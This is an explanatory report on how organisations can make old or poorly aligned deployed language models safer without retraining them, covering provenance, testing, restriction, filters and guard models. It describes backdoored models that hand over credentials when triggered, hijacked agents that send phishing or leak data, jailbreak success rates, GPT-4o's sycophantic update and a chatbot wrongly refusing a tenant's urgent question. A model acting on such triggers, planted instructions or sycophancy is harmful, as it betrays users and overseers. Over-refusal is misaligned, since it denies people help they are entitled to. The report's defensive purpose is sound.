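# Making older and poorly aligned AI models safer when they cannot be retrained

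## Which models cannot be retrained and why they stay in use

A language model is a computer program that continues a prompt by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one and adding it to the text. Chatbots, coding assistants and many document tools run on such models. Some of the models in use are several years old, others have had weak defences against misuse since training, and the organisations that run them often have no practical way to retrain them. Those organisations can still filter what goes in and comes out, limit who uses the model and for what, or add a small correction to the model itself. In this report, a *fix* is any measure that makes a model in use safer without retraining it.

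### Old models and badly trained ones

A model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers it combines with a prompt to calculate the probability of each possible next token. During training, the developer sets the weights by running the model over a huge body of text, measuring how far each prediction was from the actual next token, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After this stage the model writes fluently, but it has no particular tendency to refuse a request for, say, a convincing phishing email. Developers therefore add *safety training*, a shorter round that uses examples and ratings, from people or other models, to make the model more likely to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of data, such as a hospital's discharge letters, and the resulting model is called a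 *fine-tune*.

Ordinary conversation does not change a trained model's weights, so a flaw that safety training missed will remain unless someone intervenes. *Retraining* here means repeating the main training or the full safety training. It does not include fitting a small add-on to a frozen model.

A *legacy model* is one still in use after its maker has stopped improving or supporting it, or after safer successors have appeared. An *underaligned model* is one whose training leaves it too ready to produce harmful output, whatever its age. A model can be either one without being the other. A chatbot from 2024 with careful safety training is a legacy model, but it may be adequate for sorting customer emails. If a hobbyist trained the refusals out of a model and uploaded it last week, that model is underaligned despite being new. The two problems do sometimes occur together, and age can make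 poor alignment worse, because attackers keep publishing new ways to phrase harmful requests and a frozen model is not trained to resist them.

### What stands in the way of retraining

The most obvious reason an organisation cannot retrain a model is that it doesn't have the weights. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes how vendors of *closed* models keep the weights, the training process and the machines under their own control and sell access over the internet. The vendor handles updates and security, which is convenient for as long as it cares about that model. Customers cannot rerun the training however much they spend, and the vendor can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

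Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight* model, but they cannot repeat its training from the weights alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in 2022, but only 39% in 2025. A Swiss public consortium did release weights, data and training code together, which Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes as unusual. An organisation without the recipe can still train the weights further on its own data, but it cannot rerun the maker's safety training with one fault corrected,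 and any substitute it devises may disturb behaviour that it did not know to test.

Then there is the arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per weight per token of text. A model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

calculations. One data-centre chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ of them a second would take about 57 years. Running the finished model costs roughly two calculations per weight per token, so the same chip can answer questions all day. An organisation can therefore own a working copy and have no hope of making another. Safety training alone is far lighter, and there the shortage is more likely to be of people: somebody has to collect the examples, run the training without wrecking the model's other skills,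 and judge the outcome. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review of open-source AI, still counted the gap in computing power between the large closed-model companies and everyone else among the things that limit what open developers can do.

Even successful retraining produces a different model, so tests of the old one can't be relied on for the new one. A bank that spent months checking a model's answers against its complaints procedure would have to check them again. Much smaller changes also call for new tests. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* advises companies to test even *quantised* copies separately. Quantising stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but the copy's behaviour and security may differ from the original's.

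Finally, the one party that has the weights, the data and the computers may have stopped working on the model. Meta does not update or support its Llama models, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Upkeep then falls to whoever runs a copy, which some developers find hard. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, reported in the Japanese trade site @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), maintenance and updates had the third-largest gap of any problem between developers who had given up on open models and those who had stayed, at ten percentage points.

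### Four levels of access

The ways to make a model safer without retraining it depend on how much access people have to it. With the least access, they can only send it text and read its replies. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens. Greater access includes the *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes between prompt and answer, and full access also includes the weights.

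| Level of access | Where it usually occurs | Fixes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Most paid chat services and interfaces for programmers | Standing instructions placed before the user's prompt; limits on users and tasks; filters and guard models (separate models that label text as safe or unsafe) |
| Output probabilities | Some interfaces for programmers | All of the above, plus flags on answers that the model gave with low confidence; where the service also accepts adjustments, raising or lowering the chance of chosen tokens |
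| Internal activations | A model on the organisation's own machines, or a host that exposes them | All of the above, plus detectors that read warning signs inside the model; steering, which changes activations while the model runs |
| Weights | An open-weight model on machines the organisation controls | All of the above, plus adapters (small sets of extra weights loaded on top), other trained patches and direct edits to the weights; fine-tuning where money and staff allow |

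Which row applies depends on more than the licence. A company that rents a Llama model from an outside host can often only send and receive text, even though anybody can download the same weights. Running the model on its own machines would move that company from the first row to the last. As Business Standard points out, the company would then also have to manage the infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and compliance, so the deeper fixes bring extra work and expense.

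### How much old models are still used

In August 2026, Hugging Face published a report on open models covering the first seven months of the year. According to a summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), none of the 25 most downloaded models was from 2026, and thirteen were from 2022. Only one model was in the top 25 by both downloads and likes. theCUBE Research attributes the continued downloads of older models to developers who built older, smaller, stable models into production systems and left them there.

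That is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence about chatbots. Its standout entry, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in those seven months. It has 22.7 million weights and turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search tool can compare their meanings. It doesn't generate text, so it cannot answer a harmful request. Other popular models in Hugging Face's listings classify images or the mood of social media posts. Hugging Face reported in the spring that models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and that the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights.

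Llama is the better example of older models staying in use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models that generate text, leaving out image models and models that compare sentences. Models under 10 billion weights still made up about 75% of downloads. Cumulative Llama downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, even though Llama's maker had dropped the family. Llama models were still by far the most downloaded from any Western maker at the start of 2026, according to Interconnects, which draws on the same data and so is not independent confirmation. Llama's share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations had fallen from a peak of 44% in August 2024, but it was still 11% in February 2026. That share is probably better evidence of continued use than the download counts, because adapting a model usually takes deliberate work.

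Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts one whenever a program requests the model's files, so automated tests, bots and repeated fetches inflate the count. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose test routine kept fetching OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone was using. The count can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds only one, and cloud providers keep their own copies. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, therefore treats the counts as a sign of distribution and developer activity, not as a direct measurement of production use.

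The exact download numbers are unreliable, because the published totals conflict. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at more than 500 million in 2025 alone, which exceeds Lambert and Brand's cumulative total for the whole Llama family into 2026. Lambert and Brand filtered suspicious spikes out of part of their record, and the two teams may have counted different models as Llama.

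Longpre and colleagues tried to clean the data by counting at most one download per user per day and, for much of their analysis, ignoring downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. They reasoned that automated downloads dominate the later record and that better versions usually appear within a year. The one-year cutoff is sensible for tracking which models are popular, but it is nearly useless for studying legacy models because it removes real use of old models along with the automated downloads.

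A dataset from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many hosted models, suggests the opposite. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The figures cover only the ten busiest open models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the top ten. Longpre and colleagues also consider OpenRouter's customers and selection of models too narrow to represent the market. The drop is still too large to ignore. Developers who rent a model by the request can probably switch quickly, while those who have built a system around a downloaded copy tend to stay, though neither dataset can confirm this explanation.

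These models stay in use partly because small models are cheap, answer quickly and run on modest hardware, and because replacing one means connecting and testing the new one from scratch. A downloaded copy is also safe from sudden withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, according to @IT, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving its Claude Fable 5 model to foreign nationals. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so the service went offline for everyone, and businesses that depended on it had no notice. But no one can recall a downloaded copy if the model turns out to be dangerous.

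### The parties in the chain

A chatbot that a housing association offers its tenants can involve five roles. In this example, Meta is the *maker*, which trained the model. A *modifier*, perhaps a volunteer, fine-tuned or compressed it and uploaded the new version. A *host* runs that version on its machines and sells access. Fireworks is a host that runs and trains open models for its customers, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. The housing association is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model to use, and the tenant who types a question is the *user*. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and the law divides them differently.

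Those who modify existing models are the easiest party to overlook, and there are many of them. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes. By 1 December 2026 the total had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Outsiders made nearly all of the Qwen versions that run on ordinary computers. The AI Wire notes that Qwen itself published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions to GGUF, a common file format for that purpose. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the publisher with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other people's models. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

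The file that a deployer runs is often not the file that the maker tested. Someone else may have changed how readily the model refuses requests, on purpose or by accident. If the maker later publishes a corrected version, whoever modified the model may never rebuild their copy from it. A housing association, for example, might know only that its chatbot "runs on Llama", and not which release it uses, who modified it or what happened to its safety training.

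## Inspecting the model and choosing to retire, replace, restrict or repair it

An organisation that knows only that its chatbot "runs on Llama" doesn't yet know enough to choose a fix. It first has to confirm which model file is running and where it came from, list who uses the model and what it can access, and work out what harm could plausibly follow. Then it has to test the model on a first batch of harmful and harmless requests. Testing comes last because a result applies only to the file and setting tested, and is of little use until both are known.

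A hypothetical housing charity with 12 staff has a chatbot that receives 2,000 messages a day from tenants. The chatbot runs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. A volunteer fine-tuned the model on the charity's old advice letters, compressed it to fit the office's only suitable computer, and has since moved away.

### Confirming the file and its origin

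In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced the guidance for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the two companies advise deployers to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is the record of where a file came from and who has changed it since.

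The basic check uses a *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's billions of weights changes the hash. The deployer calculates the hash of its own copy and compares it with the one on the maker's page. A match means that the file arrived unaltered, but it doesn't prove that the page belongs to the maker. To prove the model's origin, the maker has to *sign* it by combining the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the result against the maker's public key. CoSAI (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, presents such signatures as a foundation for trust between the producers of models and their users, but they prove only a model's origin, and a maker can sign a bad model.

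Some models offered for download are fakes. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. Soon afterwards, somebody uploaded a fake version under the account name Open-OSS. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake copied the real description almost word for word and told users to run a script, which fetched a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. It topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the count. Investigators then found six more repositories with a similar script. Five had names containing "GGUF", the file format that organisations with ordinary computers are likely to look for.

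The charity's file won't match any published hash because the volunteer made it. If the original download or any notes survive, the charity can use them to check that the volunteer started from Meta's release. Otherwise, comparing the file's weights with those of Llama 3.1 may help. Cisco (2026) investigated whether signs of a model's ancestry survive further training and release by another publisher. It studied NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen families because public documents show which Nemotron models descend from Qwen. One method compared the models' weights and another compared their responses. Similarity to Llama 3.1 would not rule out later tampering, so the charity should follow Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice for unsigned files and record the file's integrity as an open risk.

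A model that gives good housing advice may still have lost its refusals. The two companies warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it worse at ordinary tasks.

### Why testing cannot replace provenance

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, called the *trigger*. Help Net Security describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model about the size of the charity's, using only a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. The researchers then ran the altered model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for letting a model work on a programmer's files. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. The researchers concluded that almost no defence in use today would detect the backdoor.

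Some rough arithmetic explains why. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. That allows

$$10{,}000^3 = 10^{12}$$

possible phrases. A tester who sends a million prompts, each with a different phrase, has one chance in a million of finding it. Every other answer can look perfectly normal.

Inspecting the model's files works better than blind testing. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that attackers used to train them, so the scanner first extracts memorised text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then ranks these fragments as possible triggers by how strongly the model focuses on them, whether its output becomes much less random, and whether approximate versions have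 the same effect. Because inexact triggers can also work, the odds above are somewhat too pessimistic, but blind testing is still hopeless. The scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, so it might miss a backdoor that makes a model write subtly bad code.

Attackers can compromise a model with very small changes. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual computing units in a model, could turn a capable model into a "sleeper agent". Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits. Help Net Security describes another experiment, in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

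The charity probably faces little danger from a deliberate backdoor. The volunteer had no obvious motive, and nobody gains much from sabotaging a tenants' chatbot. The risk is higher if the original download came from a stranger's account, and would be much higher if the chatbot held passwords or could run programs.

### Listing uses, access and plausible harms

The next step is to record who sends messages to the model and what happens to its replies. A chatbot that only displays text can mislead a reader, but one that can also look up records or send email can leak those records, and the person who causes the leak may not be a user. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent (a model connected to tools that let it act) will later read. An agent that follows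 these instructions may send private data to the attacker or download and run malicious software.

Suppose the charity discovers that its chatbot can read tenants' case files and send email from the charity's address. The volunteer set up both connections for a trial and nobody removed them, though staff almost never use either.

Microsoft and NVIDIA offer a checklist of harms, with five categories divided into 30 narrower risk types. They keep it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone can propose changes to it. A small organisation doesn't need to work through all 30 types, but the five categories help it consider more than the danger most recently in the news.

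| Risk category | A plausible harm at the charity |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A forwarded letter contains hidden instructions, and the chatbot follows them |
| Data protection | The chatbot reveals one tenant's address or rent arrears to another |
| Content | It explains how to forge a landlord's reference, or gives the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction |
| Human and AI interaction | A tenant in crisis confides in the chatbot for weeks, and no member of staff sees the messages |
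| Bias | It gives worse advice to tenants who write in imperfect English |

Refusal training addresses only part of this table. A model that refused every criminal request could still answer a reasonable question with the wrong eviction deadline, and one of the charity's tenant families could lose its home as a result.

### Running a first test

The first test should contain harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Both are needed because a model can get a perfect score on the harmful requests by refusing everything, or on the harmless ones by answering everything. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a public test of safeguards, uses this design. Experts wrote more than 1,010 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, 500 of them public, and each has a harmless counterpart. A panel of language models grades the answers against a marking guide written for each prompt. Each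 model gets separate scores for risky answers and over-refusal, and a good model scores low on both.

Standard tests save work, but they don't cover the harms specific to the charity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports the December 2026 launch of Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and mitigation tools that uses the Microsoft and NVIDIA risk categories. The charity might take some prompts from Model Risk Bench and base the rest on messages in its own inbox, with names removed. It should send them all through the live chatbot, with the same standing instructions and compressed model file that tenants use.

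Suppose the charity writes 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. The chatbot complies with 19 of the harmful requests, an attack success rate of 38%, and refuses four of the harmless ones, including a question from a tenant who wants to change the locks because a violent former partner still has a key. If the charity gets 2,000 messages a day and one in 500 is harmful, it receives four harmful requests a day and the chatbot complies with about three every two days. The daily number of mistaken refusals is harder to estimate, because the harmless test questions deliberately resemble harmful requests and most real questions don't. Applying the 8% refusal rate to all 2,000 messages would give 160 people turned away each day, which is probably too high. A test this small can reveal common failures but is likely to miss rare ones.

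### How badly a capable model can score

In September 2025, CAISI measured poor alignment in three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that evaluators compared them with four models from US companies (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering safety, software engineering, science and mathematics. For the safety part, they sent harmful requests inside publicly known *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. The DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95 to 100% of tests, and the US models did so in 5 to 12%.

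GovConExec reports 94% for DeepSeek and 8% for the US models, but the two accounts may cover different models or prompts. It also reports that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to be hijacked. In the test environments, hijacked agents often sent phishing emails or leaked credentials.

CAISI's comparison may have favoured the closed models. TechRepublic says that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than through the vendors' services, but the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 have never been public. CAISI may therefore have tested those two with their makers' filters on, in which case part of the gap comes from the filters and not from the models' training. CAISI is also a US agency, and it was comparing American products with Chinese ones. Neither point is likely to account for the whole of a gap of more than 80 percentage points, and an organisation that downloads a model's weights does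 not get the maker's filters anyway.

Later results suggest that the weakness is common among open-weight models but not inevitable. CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US reference models. But GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI also assessed DeepSeek V4 and estimated that the leading Chinese models were about eight months behind the American ones in capability, but this estimate doesn't measure how readily V4 refuses harmful requests.

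In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models that it says it funds itself. The tests included hijacking through planted instructions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a new open model from the American company Nvidia. So an organisation that replaces an old open model with the latest one can't assume the new one is safer.

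### Retire, replace, restrict or repair

After the inspection, the organisation has four choices, which it can combine.

| Choice | What it involves | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Retire | Switching the model off and giving the work to people or ordinary software | Severe harm that no available fix prevents; few users; an easy alternative |
| Replace | Moving the same work to another model | A tested, safer model is available; moving is cheap; nobody can establish where the current file came from |
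| Restrict | Keeping the model but removing some of its users, tasks, data or tools | Most of the danger comes from something that the service can do without |
| Repair | Keeping the service and changing the output through filters, steering or patches | The failures are specific enough to test for; moving would take a long time; someone can maintain the fix |

Restricting the model is usually the quickest option. If a chatbot has no access to email, no jailbreak can make it send an email. Restriction also works against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which most filters can't be relied on to stop.

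The amount of work needed to replace a model depends largely on how much testing the old one has had. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece in favour of open weights, gives the example of a company that has checked a model against hundreds of internal cases and would have to repeat every check on a new one. The new model may also need different standing instructions and a new fine-tune.

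Repair delays that cost but seldom removes it, because the organisation will probably have to move eventually. A simple comparison shows when the delay pays for itself. Let $M$ be the hours of work needed to move and $L$ the number of months before the new model would itself need replacing. Each month of delay then saves roughly $M/L$ hours. If a fix takes $S$ hours to set up, needs $u$ extra hours of upkeep a month and stays in place for $T$ months, delay saves work when

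$$\frac{M}{L} > \frac{S}{T} + u.$$

Suppose a bank would need 5,000 hours to approve a new model that lasts 36 months. Each month it delays replacement saves about 139 hours. A fix that takes 200 hours to set up and 40 a month to maintain averages about 57 hours a month over a year, so the bank saves about 82 hours a month by repairing the old model. For a small organisation with little testing to repeat, repair may take more hours than replacement. The formula leaves out the harm that the fix fails to prevent, which can matter far more than the hours. A bank shouldn't keep a dangerous model just because approving a new one takes a long time.

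Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that an organisation can update quickly, because retraining and redistributing weights may be too slow to counter new threats. They list input and output filters, limits on access and request rates, and human oversight. Most of these controls can also stay in place when the organisation changes models, whereas a patch to the weights works only for the model it was made for.

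### The charity's decision

Retiring the chatbot would leave 12 people to answer 2,000 messages a day. At three minutes each, this would take 100 hours a day, the full working time of more than 13 staff. A page of standard answers could cover some messages, but the charity would probably still leave many tenants without a reply.

Replacing the model is more attractive. Suppose that moving to a new one would take 150 hours, mostly spent checking advice, and that the new model would last 24 months, so each month of delay saves 6.25 hours. Filters that take 30 hours to install and four hours a month to maintain would average nine hours a month over six months. Repair would therefore take about 16 hours more in total, but the charity can't find 150 hours this month, and the filters will still be useful with the next model.

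The charity combines three of the choices. It disconnects the model from the case files and the email account that afternoon, since hardly anyone will miss them. It then sends any message that mentions violence, self-harm or a court date to a member of staff, and starts looking for filters to deal with the 19 failures. It also gives itself six months to test a replacement. If the filters don't work, or if they turn away too many tenants with urgent questions, the charity can consider patching the model itself. Even the deeper fixes are possible, because the charity has the weights on its own machine.

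The file's unknown history would matter more if the chatbot kept its old access. A hidden trigger can do much less once the chatbot can only display text to one tenant at a time.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-4o

OpenAI tried most of these choices on one model in under a year. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model flattering and far too ready to agree with users. OpenAI first changed the *system prompt*, the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem within days. It then restored the previous version. The prompt change needed no new weights, and the rollback was possible because OpenAI still had the old ones. Any deployer can also keep the last version that worked.

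In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Users' attachment to a model evidently makes it harder to replace, and accuracy tests would not have predicted that attachment.

The next change restricted when GPT-4o would answer but left the model itself unchanged. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. A user who selected GPT-4o could therefore receive some replies from another model.

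OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It announced no changes "at this time" to the API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. OpenAI did not commit to keeping GPT-4o in the API, so a business that still depends on it has to watch the company's retirement notices.

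Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to suicides. These allegations are separate from OpenAI's acknowledgment that the April update made the model too agreeable. In its retirement notice, OpenAI gave no safety reason for removing the model, so the removal isn't evidence for the allegations.

### Two objections to repairing old models

Critics can object that a fix keeps a bad model in use. Once the filter works and the complaints stop, replacing the model seems less urgent, and a fix meant to last six months stays in place for three years. GPT-4o gives this objection some support. After OpenAI brought it back to ChatGPT, it stayed there for another six months, and OpenAI built routing around it in the meantime.

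The alternative to a repaired model is often the same model without repairs, and withholding a filter does nothing to reduce the work of replacing it. This is a convincing reason for repair at a charity that would otherwise leave its chatbot exposed for months. It is much weaker for a company that rents its model by the request and could switch to a tested alternative next week. That company may be using the fix as an excuse to delay replacement. A fixed review date helps, but only if somebody has the authority to switch the model off on that date even if the replacement isn't ready.

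Another objection, which is true and which nobody can change, is that repairing one copy of a model leaves every other copy as it was. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that the original developer can no longer monitor or restrict the use of weights after their release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions on Hugging Face from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. Someone who wants help with a phishing email can download one of those instead of using the charity's chatbot.

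When a charity runs its own copy of an open-weight model, that copy is the one that may give a tenant the wrong eviction deadline or leak a case file. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control after release, because the developer no longer controls access to the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers have studied reliable defences for open-weight models less thoroughly than those for closed ones, so a deployer can't rely on a ready-made set of proven defences.

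The objection should still affect what a deployer repairs first. Blocking a recipe that anyone can get from an uncensored copy does little to make the world safer, although the charity has good reasons not to supply it. The charity should start by correcting dangerous housing advice, protecting tenants' records and getting people in crisis to a member of staff, because these repairs prevent harms that no other copy of the model would have caused.

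## Controls placed around the model: instructions, limits and filters

The housing charity has cut its chatbot off from the case files and the email account, but the model still complied with 19 of the 50 harmful test requests. Several controls can reduce that number, and even a company that can only exchange text with a rented model can use them.

### A safety instruction in the system prompt

The easiest control for a deployer to add is a set of safety instructions in the system prompt. The charity might tell its model to answer only housing questions, keep each tenant's details private, and give the number of an advice line when somebody mentions a court date. When these instructions come before a tenant's message about a court date, the model is more likely to continue with a referral to the advice line.

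A model can ignore the instructions in its system prompt. The system prompt and the user's message are both text, and the model gives one more weight than the other only because it was trained to. An underaligned model has usually had less of this training, so it is likely to follow instructions less reliably than a well-aligned model, even though it needs them more. A persistent user may also get the model to ignore the system prompt or print it, so the prompt is a poor place for passwords and private notes.

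An instruction also cannot make up for missing facts. Telling a model "Do not give wrong deadlines" does not help if it has never learned the right ones, but stating the correct deadline in the system prompt may well fix the error. A vague instruction such as "Refuse anything dangerous" could make the model turn away more people like the tenant who wanted to change the locks. The charity should send its 100 test requests again after every edit to the instructions.

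### Narrowing the task

Most deployers want a model for one job, and describing that job is easier than listing everything that could go wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) explains how Uber enforces such a description for its customer-facing assistants. A second model checks each message against a written list of permitted requests, an *allowlist*, before the assistant receives it, and checks each reply against a similar list before the user sees it.

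The team tested several kinds of list on four imaginary assistants, for office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. The test messages included attacks and *out-of-domain* requests, which are unrelated to the assistant's job but may be harmless.

| Rules given to the checking model | Attacks stopped | Out-of-domain requests stopped | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
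| An allowlist, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| The revised allowlist and the forbidden list together | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

Pal and colleagues prefer the allowlist alone because it has the best overall accuracy, 95.9%. But accuracy gives equal weight to a blocked customer and a successful attack, so a bank might sensibly choose both lists and accept the extra complaints. Templates and a language model produced most of the test messages, so the exact figures may not hold for real users. Uber reports that its system, in production, blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should block, but Uber was evaluating its own system.

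A strict allowlist could harm the charity's tenants by blocking messages about crises. A message about a violent partner isn't strictly a housing question, and a tenant might include it with a question about the boiler. Uber's checker blocked 92.2% of test messages that combined a permitted request with something off-limits. The charity therefore has to list crises explicitly and send those messages to staff. Narrowing the task also doesn't prevent harm within it, such as a forged landlord's reference or a wrong answer to an honest question.

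### Permissions, rate limits and human review

Removing a tool is the surest way to stop its misuse. If a service needs the tool, the operator can often narrow its permissions. For example, a chatbot that confirms repair appointments needs to look up one tenant's appointments, but not to change them or open anyone else's. Tighter permissions limit what an attack can do, but they don't stop the model from giving bad advice.

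A *rate limit* caps how many messages one person can send in a given time. It helps because many attacks rely on repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1 - 0.98^{n},$$

or about 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. A limit of ten messages an hour would hold an attacker to the lower figure for that hour. It wouldn't stop a request that works the first time, and it is weak wherever people can open new accounts freely. The charity also has tenants who type one short line at a time, so ten may be too few.

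Human review is the control most likely to catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Staff who review replies before they are sent can prevent harm, but a message that arrives at 2 a.m. may wait until morning, so the chatbot should give an emergency number in the meantime. Reviewing replies after they are sent can only improve later answers. Reviewers also get tired, and they may start to dismiss alerts by habit when most are false.

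Free software can organise the review queue. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes Coop, a tool for reviewing flagged material and reporting child sexual abuse images. OpenAI has connected its own free detector for such images to Coop. To be approved to use the detector, an organisation that accepts image uploads must have a way to review and report what it flags, so it needs people as well as software.

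### Sending risky messages to a safer model

*Routing* means checking each message and sending the risky ones to a different model, as OpenAI did with messages from distressed GPT-4o users. Its main advantage over blocking is that false alarms do little harm, because a user whose harmless message goes to a safer model still gets an answer, though perhaps a slower one.

Using the safer model for every message would cost more and require more testing than using it for only some. If it costs ten times as much per message, sending it 3% of messages raises the bill by 27%, while sending it all of them would raise the bill tenfold. The charity would need 150 hours to move all its advice to a new model, but a model that handles only messages about violence and self-harm needs checking only on those subjects.

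Routing doesn't help with risky messages the checker misses, because the old model still answers them. It can also create a privacy problem if the safer model belongs to an outside company, because the charity would be sending that company its tenants' most personal messages.

### How a guard model works

Filtering and routing both need a way to recognise risky text. A list of forbidden words is fast but crude. It would treat "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?" alike, to borrow an example from Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. A guard model can take the rest of the sentence into account. A typical one works like this:

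1. Somebody writes a policy that defines what is harmful and what is allowed, ideally with examples close to the line. Many guards come with a fixed set of categories chosen by their makers.
2. When a user sends a message, the software passes it to the guard.
3. The guard calculates a score for how likely the message is to break the policy.
4. The software compares the score with a *threshold* that the deployer has set.
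5. If the score reaches the threshold, the software acts. It can block the message, route it elsewhere, hold it for staff or simply record it. Otherwise, the message goes to the main model.
6. The software checks the main model's reply in the same way before the user sees it.

Some guards are language models that answer with the word "safe" or "unsafe". One way to get a score from them is to compare the probabilities of the two words:

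$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}$$

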